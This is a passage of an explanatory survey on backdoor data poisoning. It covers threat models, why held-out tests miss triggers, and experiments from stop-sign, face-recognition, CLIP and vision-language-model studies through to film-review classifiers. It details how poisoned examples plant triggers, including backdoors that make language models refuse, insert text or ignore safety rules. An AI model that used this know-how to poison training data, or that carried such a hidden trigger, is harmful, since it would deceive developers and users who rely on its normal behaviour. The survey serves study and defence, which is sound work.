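# Backdoor data poisoning: the threat model, and how the risk extends from image classifiers to other learned systems

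## What a backdoor is and what the attacker controls

Backdoor data poisoning is an attack on computer systems that learn from examples. The attacker adds some examples of their own to the data the system learns from. The trained system works as its owner expects except when its input contains a particular feature, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a message. It then does what the attacker chose. Researchers first demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in 2017, and later extended it to text classifiers, malware detectors and large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

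Nobody reads a modern training set from end to end. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) argue that training sets became vulnerable as models needed more data and developers automated or outsourced its collection, without trustworthy human supervision.

### Training, testing and the basic terms

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Its developer starts with a training set, in which each input has a label, the category that a person or some other process has marked as correct. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to match its predictions to the labels as closely as it can. Because a model can do well on its training examples and still fail on new ones, the developer measures accuracy on a held-out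 test set, which contains labelled examples not used in training.

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a spam filter as their example. The attacker takes typical spam, adds a small mark such as a special character, and labels these emails "not spam". A filter trained on them learns to associate the mark with that label, so the attacker can add the mark to later spam and get most of it through. The filter still sorts unmarked mail normally, so the user has no reason to suspect an attack.

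Four measures recur in the experiments. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, and clean accuracy is its performance on inputs without the trigger. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training data. For example, a hundred poisoned emails in a training set of a million give a poison count of 100 and a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The choice of which to hold fixed matters because a constant count becomes a lower rate as the training set grows.

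### The formal definition

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, borrowed the word "backdoor" from ordinary software, where it means hidden code that behaves normally until someone enters a secret password. Their definition keeps the password, under the name of a key. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$ that maps an input $x$ to a label. The attacker picks a target label $y^t$, a key $k$, and a function $\Sigma$ that turns the key into a whole set $\Sigma(k)$ of triggered inputs. The attacker then wants

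$$\Pr\big(f_\theta(x^b) = y^t\big) \text{ to be high for } x^b \in \Sigma(k),$$

where "high" might mean above 90%, and at the same time wants accuracy on clean test inputs to stay high. The probability in the formula is the attack success rate.

The function $\Sigma$ is needed because a key rarely reaches the model twice in the same form. If the key is a photograph of the attacker's face, a camera will never reproduce it pixel for pixel, so $\Sigma(k)$ has to contain the photograph and slightly altered versions of it. If the key is a pair of glasses, $\Sigma(k)$ contains images of any face wearing those glasses. This set is far more varied, so an attacker will typically need more poisoned examples to cover it.

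To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds $n$ poisoned pairs $(x_i^p, y_i^p)$ to a clean training set $D$ of $N$ examples, with $n$ much smaller than $N$. In the attacks of Chen and colleagues, every poisoned label $y_i^p$ is the target label. The poisoned inputs can differ from the inputs the attacker later shows the system, because the model generalises from the poisoned inputs to the later ones, much as it generalises from training photographs to new ones.

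They also measured how often inputs made with a *wrong* key produce the target label, aiming for 0%. This is a useful check of whether the backdoor depends on a secret, such as the one particular pair of glasses that a door-entry system responds to. If the system admitted anyone in any glasses, somebody would soon discover the fault.

The definition of a backdoor has to be adapted for language models because they have no fixed list of labels. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) keeps both parts of the definition: the attack should succeed often when the trigger is present, and the model's behaviour and capabilities should stay the same when it is absent. But because the output is free text, the experimenter must also decide which outputs count as the target behaviour, and attack success rates are hard to compare between studies that decide this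 differently.

### Why ordinary training produces the fault

A training algorithm needs a number to reduce. For each example a loss function measures how far the model's prediction lies from the label, and the algorithm looks for parameters that make the sum of these losses small. With poison in the training set the sum has two parts:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i^p), y_i^p\big).$$

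This expression contains no information about where an example came from. The algorithm reduces the total, and it will reduce both parts if it can find parameters that do so.

Whether a model can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples depends on how much the two kinds of input overlap. If an attacker labels a few plain photographs of stop signs "speed limit", they conflict with the correctly labelled stop signs, which look the same and far outnumber them. A model that fits the poisoned examples will then tend to do worse on the clean ones. If every mislabelled sign carries a yellow sticker, the conflict mostly disappears, because hardly any clean example has the sticker and the clean data therefore places almost no constraint on how the model classifies signs that do.

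*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares a backdoored model to two networks that receive the same image. One classifies the image, the other only checks for the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the model's owner fixes the architecture, but a large network has enough parameters to do both jobs within that architecture.

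Manoj and Blum turned this intuition, which they call "learning two classifiers in one", into theorems about classifiers with two labels. The linear case fits in a few lines. A linear spam filter describes each email as a list of features $x$, computes a weighted sum $\langle w^*, x\rangle$, and decides by its sign. Suppose that ordinary email never uses some direction $\eta$ in the space of features (a character string that nobody types, for instance). Then $\langle \eta, x\rangle = 0$ for every clean email, and the honest weights $w^*$ put nothing on $\eta$ either. Now replace $w^*$ by $w^* + c\,\eta$. A clean email gets the score

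$$\langle w^* + c\,\eta,\; x\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle,$$

exactly as before. An email with the trigger added gets

$$\langle w^* + c\,\eta,\; x + \eta\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle + c\,\lVert\eta\rVert^2,$$

and a large enough $c$ outweighs everything else in the message. Clean accuracy has not moved at all. The poisoned examples are what push $c$ up during training, since the clean ones are indifferent to it.

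For the general case, they define "memorization capacity" as the number of separate regions of irrelevant input that a class of models can label arbitrarily without changing its predictions on clean data. Within their framework, a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least one over the regions that the attacker's triggers can reach, and a capacity of zero rules it out. If the clean data occupy $s$ dimensions of a $d$-dimensional space, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - s$. The capacity is zero for a linear classifier whose boundary must pass through the origin and whose clean data fill a solid convex region around the origin, because no direction is unused and any change to the predictions lowers accuracy on clean data.

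The theorems also give a number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack to succeed, though fewer may be enough. This number depends on the complexity of the model class, the attack success rate and the tolerated chance of failure, but not on the number of clean examples. As the clean data grows, the poisoning rate can therefore approach zero while the attack still works.

It is less clear how far this applies to real networks. The proofs assume that some model in the class classifies all clean data correctly and that the learner finds the parameters with the lowest training error, whereas large networks are trained with approximate procedures that stop early and do not guarantee the lowest error. The theory therefore explains why a backdoor is possible but does not predict how many poisoned examples a particular network would require. It also shows that the backdoor depends on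 the model's spare capacity. When Manoj and Blum limit the size of a linear classifier's weights and allow only small triggers, the learner can no longer fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly, and the remaining error is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

### What the attacker can change, know and trigger

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can do. Reports of backdoor attacks differ so much on these points that a success rate means little unless the threat model is stated with it.

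Attackers differ in whether they can change inputs, labels or both. The spam example above requires changing both, because its poisoned emails carry a mark and a false label. An attacker who can change only the labels cannot insert a trigger and has to rely on a feature that some inputs already have. One who can change only the inputs is limited to clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example carries a label that a human checker would accept as correct. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, give malware classification as a practical example of this last case, since anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence service and anti-virus signatures then supply the label. They add that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned data.

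An attacker's control depends partly on how many examples they can place. Chen and colleagues objected that earlier work on poisoning mostly assumed control of a large part of the data, such as 20%. They limited the attacker to between a few examples and a few tens, because one dishonest member of a data-collection team could slip in that many. For language models, control also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text drawn mostly from the web. Post-training covers the later stages (instruction examples, preference ratings, reinforcement learning) that turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Outsiders can tamper with some of the web text, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose ranks an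 attacker might join. Because more training follows pretraining, an attacker who poisons pretraining data depends on persistence, the survival of the backdoor through further training on clean data.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model and about the training data that others supply. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about it, and gray-box when the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Chen and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who knows neither the architecture nor the parameters and has seen none of the clean training data. An attacker can succeed with this little knowledge in the linear setting, where Manoj and Blum prove that a direction picked at random will very probably work as a trigger if the space has far more dimensions than the data use. *MetaBackdoor*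 (2026), which studies attacks on language models where the trigger depends on the length of the input, assumes an attacker who knows somewhat more. This attacker knows the format of the fine-tuning data and can estimate how the model will count the length of a text, but cannot alter the weights after training, choose the training settings or interfere with deployment.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, when the attacker corrupts the training, and an activation phase, when the attacker sends in a triggered input. Vassilev and colleagues likewise write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. This requirement fits an attacker who walks up to a camera wearing glasses that act as the trigger, but it seems too strict for other cases. If the trigger is a phrase that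 people sometimes type, or a file path that an agent encounters on certain machines, the attacker can plant the backdoor and let users who know nothing about it set it off. The attacker then gives up control over when the fault appears and runs a larger risk that someone discovers the backdoor by accident.

Even when an attacker has all these powers over the data, an honest developer still chooses the training algorithm and runs it. Gu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who controls the training. Their user outsources training to a company or downloads a ready-made model, and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private held-out set reaches a target. A malicious trainer can poison the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. Vassilev and colleagues call direct tampering with a model's parameters "model poisoning" and list control of the training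 code as a further capability. A malicious trainer can do anything an attacker can do through the data, but a backdoor written directly into the weights is not evidence that poisoned examples could have produced it.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

The held-out test estimates how often a model errs on typical inputs, but an attacker picks a trigger that typical inputs lack. Vassilev and colleagues almost make this part of the definition of a backdoor. They say the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the fault will show in the system's everyday performance and raise suspicion.

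A little arithmetic shows how rare is rare enough. Suppose that the trigger occurs naturally in one input in a million and that the developer tests on 10,000 inputs drawn from normal use. The chance that the test contains at least one triggered input is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the test holds no information about the backdoor whatever. And if a triggered input does turn up and the model fails on it, measured accuracy drops by one part in 10,000, which is 0.01 percentage points. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 500 errors on such a test, and nothing marks out the 501st. To have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger even once, the developer would need roughly three million test inputs. A trigger that never occurs by accident defeats a test of any size.

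The rate of one in a million is only an illustration, but the attacker chooses the trigger and can usually choose a rarer one.

The problem is worse when the developer makes the held-out test by setting aside part of the same poisoned collection. Some poisoned examples then end up in the test with the attacker's labels still attached. A backdoored model gives the attacker's label on these examples and is marked correct, while a clean model is marked wrong, so the backdoor slightly raises the test score.

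### Other attacks on learned systems

Poisoning is older than backdoors, and its first targets were security tools. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, an attack on spam filters used spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would start to block legitimate mail as well. Real attackers tried something similar around 2016, when several large campaigns sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter.

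The 2008 attack aimed to make the filter useless, and it had no trigger. This kind of attack, known as availability poisoning, is easy to notice because the usual performance measures fall sharply. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes label flipping, which degrades overall performance, from backdoors, which preserve clean accuracy. Targeted poisoning is more like a backdoor. It changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, but it also has no trigger, so the attacker cannot produce the same effect on a new input by adding something to it.

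Adversarial examples involve no poisoning. The attacker searches for a small change to an input that makes an honestly trained model get it wrong. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is a fault that someone introduced deliberately. A backdoor attacker has more freedom to choose the change. An adversarial change depends on the honest model's weaknesses and may have to be worked out again for each input. Earlier researchers who fooled face recognition with adversarial glasses, for example, had to design a pair for each wearer. A backdoor attacker can choose shop-bought glasses before training starts, and different people can wear the same pair. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are designed to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs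 differently.

Prompt injection is the attack most easily confused with a backdoor in a language model, because both can begin with a strange piece of text in the input. In prompt injection, the text contains instructions, which an attacker types directly or hides in a web page or document that the model will read. The model follows them because it receives its operator's instructions and other people's text through the same channel. The attack does not change the model's weights. A backdoor is a learned response stored in the weights, and the text that triggers it need not contain instructions and may mean nothing to a model without the backdoor. *On the Privacy of LLMs* counts attacks through the prompt alone as a type of backdoor attack, alongside those through data and weights, but a narrower definition that excludes them is more useful for repairing a system. Deleting the malicious web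 page ends a prompt injection, whereas a backdoor remains in the weights after its trigger is deleted from a page, and another input containing the trigger can still activate it.

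## Image classifiers: the stop sign and the face-recognition system

### Handwritten digits

The first demonstration used one of the easiest tasks in image recognition, classifying handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of digits. A convolutional network scans an image with many learned filters, each of which responds to a local shape such as an edge. Without a backdoor, the network reached 99.5% accuracy. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in every ordinary image in the collection, so a clean digit could not set off the backdoor.

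To poison the data, they copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to each copy and gave it a false label. The originals stayed in the training set with their correct labels. For example, the network was trained on a handwritten 3 labeled "3" and on a copy with a different label, and the bright pixel was the only difference between the two images.

The simplest attack made the network read one chosen digit as another when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of digits, and in the worst case the network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images. A harder version, which they call all-to-all, raises each digit's label by one, so that a triggered 3 is labelled 4. The trigger alone does not determine the label, so the network still has to recognise the digit. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, against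 0.50% for a network without the backdoor, and failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered images.

The digit experiments are weak evidence of how much data an attacker needs. The lowest share of triggered copies at which Gu and colleagues report success is 10% of the training set. In some runs they also had to change the training settings before the error would settle, which only someone who runs the training can do. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) later repeated the attack by poisoning only the data, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. With a standard network and standard training, 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the set) were enough.

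### Stop signs

Gu and colleagues next tested traffic signs photographed from a car. Their network had to find each sign in the photograph and classify it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. They trained it on a US collection of 8,612 images. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note and placed at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They digitally pasted these onto training photographs, scaled to the sign's size but not adjusted to its angle, and changed the label of each triggered stop sign to "speed limit".

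| Trigger | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The backdoors did little apparent harm to average accuracy, and the network with the flower backdoor scored higher than the honest one. With the bomb backdoor, however, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A buyer who checked each class separately might have caught this, but probably only with an honest network's score for comparison, since a mediocre model could also score 76.3%.

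In a second attack, the backdoor made the network assign a random wrong class to any sign with the trigger. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square dropped to 1.3%. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of the same signs correctly, so the yellow square alone causes some errors, and the backdoor accounts for the rest.

To test whether a digitally trained trigger would work on a real object, the researchers stuck a yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a trigger trained with digitally pasted squares can work with real paper, but not how often it would work from a moving car, as distance and light vary.

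They also looked inside the networks and found that some first-layer filters in the digit network responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign network, probably because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its trigger detector over several layers. In its last convolutional layer, however, three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger left the other neurons' activity unchanged. This fits the idea of a second network hidden inside the first. Defenders can look for such neurons, which is why some of the detectors covered in "Searching for an unknown trigger" examine a model's internal activity.

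### Retraining for Swedish signs

Many developers download an image network that somebody else trained on a related task and retrain only its last layers, a practice known as transfer learning. It works because the earlier layers detect shapes and textures that are useful for many tasks. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the original network therefore needs it to survive the retraining.

Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting the backdoored US network to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes, as a user who had downloaded it might. They kept the convolutional layers and trained new final layers on clean Swedish photographs. The adapted network's accuracy on clean signs was 74.9%, slightly above the 72.7% of a network adapted from a US model without the backdoor. When the signs carried the trigger, accuracy fell by about 13 points to 61.6% for the backdoored network and by 2.5 points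 to 70.2% for the other.

The backdoor survived in a much weaker form. Most triggered Swedish signs still got the right label, and the experiment measured only lost accuracy, not whether the attacker could obtain a chosen answer. The paper's abstract reports a larger drop, 25%, but this came after Gu and colleagues manually increased the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons, which an attacker who can only supply data cannot do. When they multiplied those weights by 20, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1% and clean accuracy to 68.3%.

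How the user retrains the network probably matters a good deal. The neurons that respond to the trigger are in the layers that the user did not retrain, and Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still fired on Swedish signs with the trigger. Retraining every layer might have changed them.

At the time, a user could easily have downloaded such a model. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular public list of trained networks, where anyone could edit the page and point an entry at a different file. The list's download script compared each file with a published checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. But 22 entries had no checksum, and one well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, which none of the model's 24 comments mentioned.

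### An insider and a face-recognition system

The experiments with digits and signs assumed a malicious trainer. In the same year, Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition system under their much weaker threat model, in which a black-box insider can only slip a few images into the training data.

The researchers trained a face-recognition network, DeepID, from scratch on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. When trained without poisoned data, the network identified 97.83% of test faces correctly. When scoring the attacks, the researchers counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, since a security system would probably reject a less confident match.

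In the first attack, the attacker wants the system to identify a photograph of one person, called the key, as someone else. The attacker makes five copies of the key, adds faint random noise to each (at most 5 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) and labels them with the other person's name. Chen and colleagues repeated this ten times with different people. Each time, the model gave the false name to the key and to all 20 new noisy copies, while accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

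Only five of the 600,000 images were poisoned, but the model trained on them more often than that ratio suggests. To keep common faces from dominating, the training procedure drew 90 images of every person in each pass over the data. A person in this collection has somewhat under 500 images on average, so if five of the target's images are poisoned, about one of them turns up in each of the 450 passes. The attack was also easier because the test images were nearly identical to the poisoned ones. The result shows that a network can memorise one picture under the wrong name, but not that the same person could walk up to a camera on another day and get in.

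A pattern key is more ambitious, since it should work on any face. Chen and colleagues first tried blending a faint image over the whole photograph. If $x$ is the photograph and $k$ the pattern, the blended image is

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training images, where a colleague might notice the pattern, and a larger one later. With a pattern of random noise at $\alpha = 0.2$ in 115 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 1.83% when they tested at $\alpha = 0.1$, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. The model had learned something that grows with the strength of the pattern, even beyond the strength it met in training.

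An attacker can't blend noise over their own face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tested glasses as the trigger. They pasted the glasses into images digitally, at 20% strength in training and full strength in the test. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%, which is the source of the paper's often-repeated figure of "around 50" samples. The same number of images with large black-framed reading glasses gave only 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisoned images, every pair they tried passed 90%, so the number needed varied about tenfold with the choice of glasses.

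### Real glasses on real people

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses, from five angles in each pair. In each test, they held one person out and poisoned the training data with 20 photographs of the other four and up to 180 digitally edited images, so the model was never trained on the face it would later misidentify. They found that the attack needed both kinds of poison to succeed.

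With the sunglasses, the success rate reached 100% for two of the five people after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. The attack was harder with the reading glasses, though after 80 poisoned images at least one of each person's five photographs worked. Each rate is based on only five photographs, so one photograph changes it by 20 percentage points. A person trying to enter a building may need only one angle that works, and some of the successful photographs showed little more than the side of the glasses.

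They then repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers other researchers had trained on 2.6 million images of faces. They trained only its last layer on the poisoned data, so the early layers were clean and the final one was poisoned, the reverse of the Swedish experiment. The five-image attack still worked every time. The faded purple sunglasses needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach a 95.12% success rate, whereas 57 had been enough for over 90% on the first network. But the random-noise pattern became easier to plant, and the real glasses worked about as well as before. Starting from a clean model made some triggers harder to plant but did not rule out the attack.

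### Poison with correct labels

All of these attacks leave plainly mislabelled images in the training set, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit" or a photograph of one man under another person's name. Goldblum and colleagues object that the attacks in most backdoor research require access to the labelling process, and that a person who looked through the samples would probably notice the wrong labels.

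Turner and colleagues tested how much work it would take to find poisoned images by inspection. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and sorted the images by loss. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned and visibly mislabelled, so a person checking those 300 could have uncovered the attack in an afternoon.

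Turner and colleagues found that the obvious way round this, adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. If the target is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger to photographs of birds and leaves the labels alone. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class out of ten. The model can already classify these photographs by the birds in them, so it learns little from the trigger.

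Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise. Take a correctly labelled image $x$ with label $y$, and a separate model that the attacker has trained. The attacker looks for the small change to the image that raises this model's loss the most,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big),$$

then adds the trigger and keeps the label $y$. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the picture recognisable to a person. The victim's model cannot easily use the bird's ordinary features, and the trigger becomes the easiest way to get the label right. (They also tried a generative model that shifts the image slightly towards another class, which worked less well.)

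With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes, and clean accuracy did not change noticeably. A less visible trigger needed about 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set. Measurements during training supported the explanation. The model quickly fitted the poisoned images, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout, so it had relied on the trigger instead of learning to recognise those birds. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the model failed on the whole class whenever the trigger was missing.

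This answers the objection about labels, because someone who compares each picture with its label finds nothing wrong. However, clean-label attacks need more poison and, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), generally succeed less often. Turner and colleagues gave their attacker more knowledge than Chen and colleagues did, including the network's architecture and samples of similar data, and the attack weakened when the attacker knew less. Turner and colleagues also judged for themselves whether the altered images still matched their labels, and some blur is normal in photographs as small as those in CIFAR-10.

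Inspecting the training images for a strange mark may not help either. Goldblum and colleagues describe a clean-label method, the hidden trigger attack, in which the trigger is absent from the training set and first appears when the attacker uses the backdoor. The attacker slightly alters ordinary images of the target class so that a network represents them internally much as it represents images containing the trigger.

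### Models trained on images and captions

The objection about labels mostly did not apply to the next generation of image models, because nobody was checking the labels. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions as they appear on the web. Its image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ turn a picture $a$ and a caption $b$ into lists of numbers of the same length. Training raises the similarity $\langle f(a), g(b)\rangle$ for pairs that belong together and lowers it for pairs that do not, a method called contrastive learning. To classify a new photograph, the user writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the one most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories.

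Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted a backdoor in a contrastive image-text model by adding a small checkerboard patch to various images and pairing them with captions about the target category. Unlike an ordinary classifier, such a model can learn to match a patched picture of a cat with a caption about basketball by moving either the picture's representation or the caption's, and only moving the picture's creates a backdoor in the image encoder. They therefore used many different captions about basketball, so that it is easier for the model to change how it represents the shared patch than to change how it represents every caption.

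"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" describes a backdoor attack on models trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned images from the web. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the set, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time, using a patch that covered less than 1% of each picture. Clean accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. According to the paper, earlier clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average, a rate 100 times as high.

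They also varied the size of the training set while holding the number of poisoned images fixed. Because each run took a lot of compute, they measured how similar the model's representations of two triggered images were, which predicts how often the model will put both in the same category. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the set held 50,000 images or three million. With 75, it weakened once the set grew beyond a million. Above some threshold, the number of poisoned images seemed to matter more than their share of the training set, as one would expect from Manoj and Blum's theorems. Model size also mattered. A model with one million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with five million acquired it in some runs, and one with thirty million acquired it every time. This fits the idea that a backdoor needs spare capacity.

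Three million images is still a small set for this kind of model. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which used the same collection to study defences, notes that the original CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned images, not their share of the set, 300 would also be enough at that size, a rate of less than one in a million. If the number needed keeps rising with the size of the set, as the runs with 75 images hint, the attacker would need more.

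Many users of such a model do transfer learning: they discard the captions and train a simple classifier on top of the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis found some cases where the backdoor worked in zero-shot classification but not in a classifier built this way from the same encoder, and they could not explain why. As with the Swedish signs, how much of the backdoor remains depends on what someone does with the poisoned model afterwards.

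The more recent *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes an attack that needs no patch. The trigger is a concept that some images already contain, and the attacker gives those images the target label without altering their pixels. The paper assumes a strong attacker, with full control over training. Because the concept occurs in ordinary photographs, someone is more likely to discover the backdoor by accident than if the trigger were a bomb sticker.

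### Models that answer in words

Newer vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. An attacker can make such a model do much more than output a wrong category, and the trigger can be in the picture, the user's text, or both.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compared 12 attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with seven billion parameters. It fine-tuned both on about 20,000 clean examples, with a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. The five target behaviours were refusing to answer, adding the attacker's text to a normal answer, ignoring safety rules, replacing one concept with another, and describing every triggered picture as if it were one particular image.

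The small patch from the stop-sign experiments mostly failed. On LLaVA-1.5, it produced a refusal in 0.0% of triggered cases and the added text in 0.0%. The model followed 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present, but it had followed 35.6% before fine-tuning, so this is no evidence of a backdoor. Blending a pattern over the whole picture, as Chen and colleagues had done with faces, was far more effective on LLaVA-1.5, with success rates from 70.2% to 97.3%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the same method reached only 29.9% to 72.2%.

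Text triggers succeeded almost every time on both models, except when the attack replaced one concept with another, where success rates ranged from 18.2% to 77.5%. When the poisoned examples contained both a picture trigger and a text trigger, the models learned mainly the text trigger. For refusals, the text trigger alone worked in almost every case, while the picture trigger alone never worked.

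When *BackdoorVLM* raised the poisoning rate to 5%, the patch produced refusals in 99.3% of triggered cases, in a set-up that left the image encoder unchanged. The low figures at 1% therefore don't show that these models resist patches, since they reflect the amount of poison at least as much as the kind of model. Both rates apply to a fairly short fine-tuning run, so the results provide little evidence about poison that enters earlier, while the image encoder is being trained on web data.

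Clean-label poisoning has also reached these models. It took longer because a caption describes a whole scene rather than a single class, and older methods could not put that much information into an altered picture. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, use a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. They steer it so that part of an ordinary photograph takes on features of a triggered one, while the picture still looks natural and its caption remains true. Their attacker publishes the dataset and knows nothing about the models that others will train on it. They report success rates above 80% on four models, including LLaVA-1.5 and a Qwen2.5-VL model, which is about as good as earlier attacks that used false captions.

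## Text classifiers, code completion and malware detectors

An attacker can slightly change every pixel of a photograph without visibly altering it. Text, code and program files consist of discrete symbols, so the attacker has to swap or add whole symbols and still end up with readable text or a working file. Swapping a word can reverse the meaning of a review, a missing bracket stops a Python file from running, and a wrong byte can stop a program from starting.

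Symbolic inputs make the attack easier in one respect, because a trigger sentence reaches a text classifier exactly as typed, whereas a pair of glasses can look different each time a camera captures it. Only the sentence's position and the surrounding words vary.

### A trigger sentence in film reviews

The simplest attack on text works like the one on traffic signs, but uses a sentence instead of a sticker. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, tried it on an LSTM (long short-term memory) network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. An LSTM reads a text word by word, updating a running summary. They trained the network on 10,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, half of them positive, and tested it on another 10,000. They assumed an attacker who holds a small part of the training data and can add to it, but knows nothing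 about the model or the training algorithm.

They made the poison by inserting a bland remark about having watched a 3D film into negative reviews and changing the label to "positive". The remark was five, ten or fifteen words long. For each length, they measured the attack success rate on 300 negative reviews containing the remark, averaged over five training runs.

With 50 poisoned reviews (0.5% of the training set), the success rate was 57.5% for the shortest remark and 78.4% for the longest. With 100 (1%), the rates were 82.0% and 95.5%, so the paper's headline figure of about 95% at 1% poisoning holds only for the longest remark, which has fifteen words. With 200 or more, every version exceeded 96%. Clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, against 84.5% for a model trained without poison. Some of the measured success may be ordinary error, since the model trained without poison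 also misclassifies about 15% of reviews, and Dai and Chen do not report how that model classifies reviews containing the remark.

The attack inserted the remark at random positions in the training reviews, often in the middle of a sentence. This taught the network to respond to it anywhere, so the attacker can later put it where it reads naturally. But the training data then contains scathing reviews labelled "positive" that all include the same out-of-place remark, which a person reading them would almost certainly notice. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, proposes an automated defence that tries to locate the words of the trigger sentence in the poisoned data.

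### Poison that never mentions the phrase

That kind of search fails if the poison does not contain the trigger. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to write such poison. It also uses a different kind of trigger, a phrase that ordinary people already use. For example, a company might measure public opinion of a phone by running posts through a sentiment classifier. If the phone's name has become a trigger for "positive", the classifier counts customers' complaints containing the name as praise, and the attacker doesn't have to send it anything.

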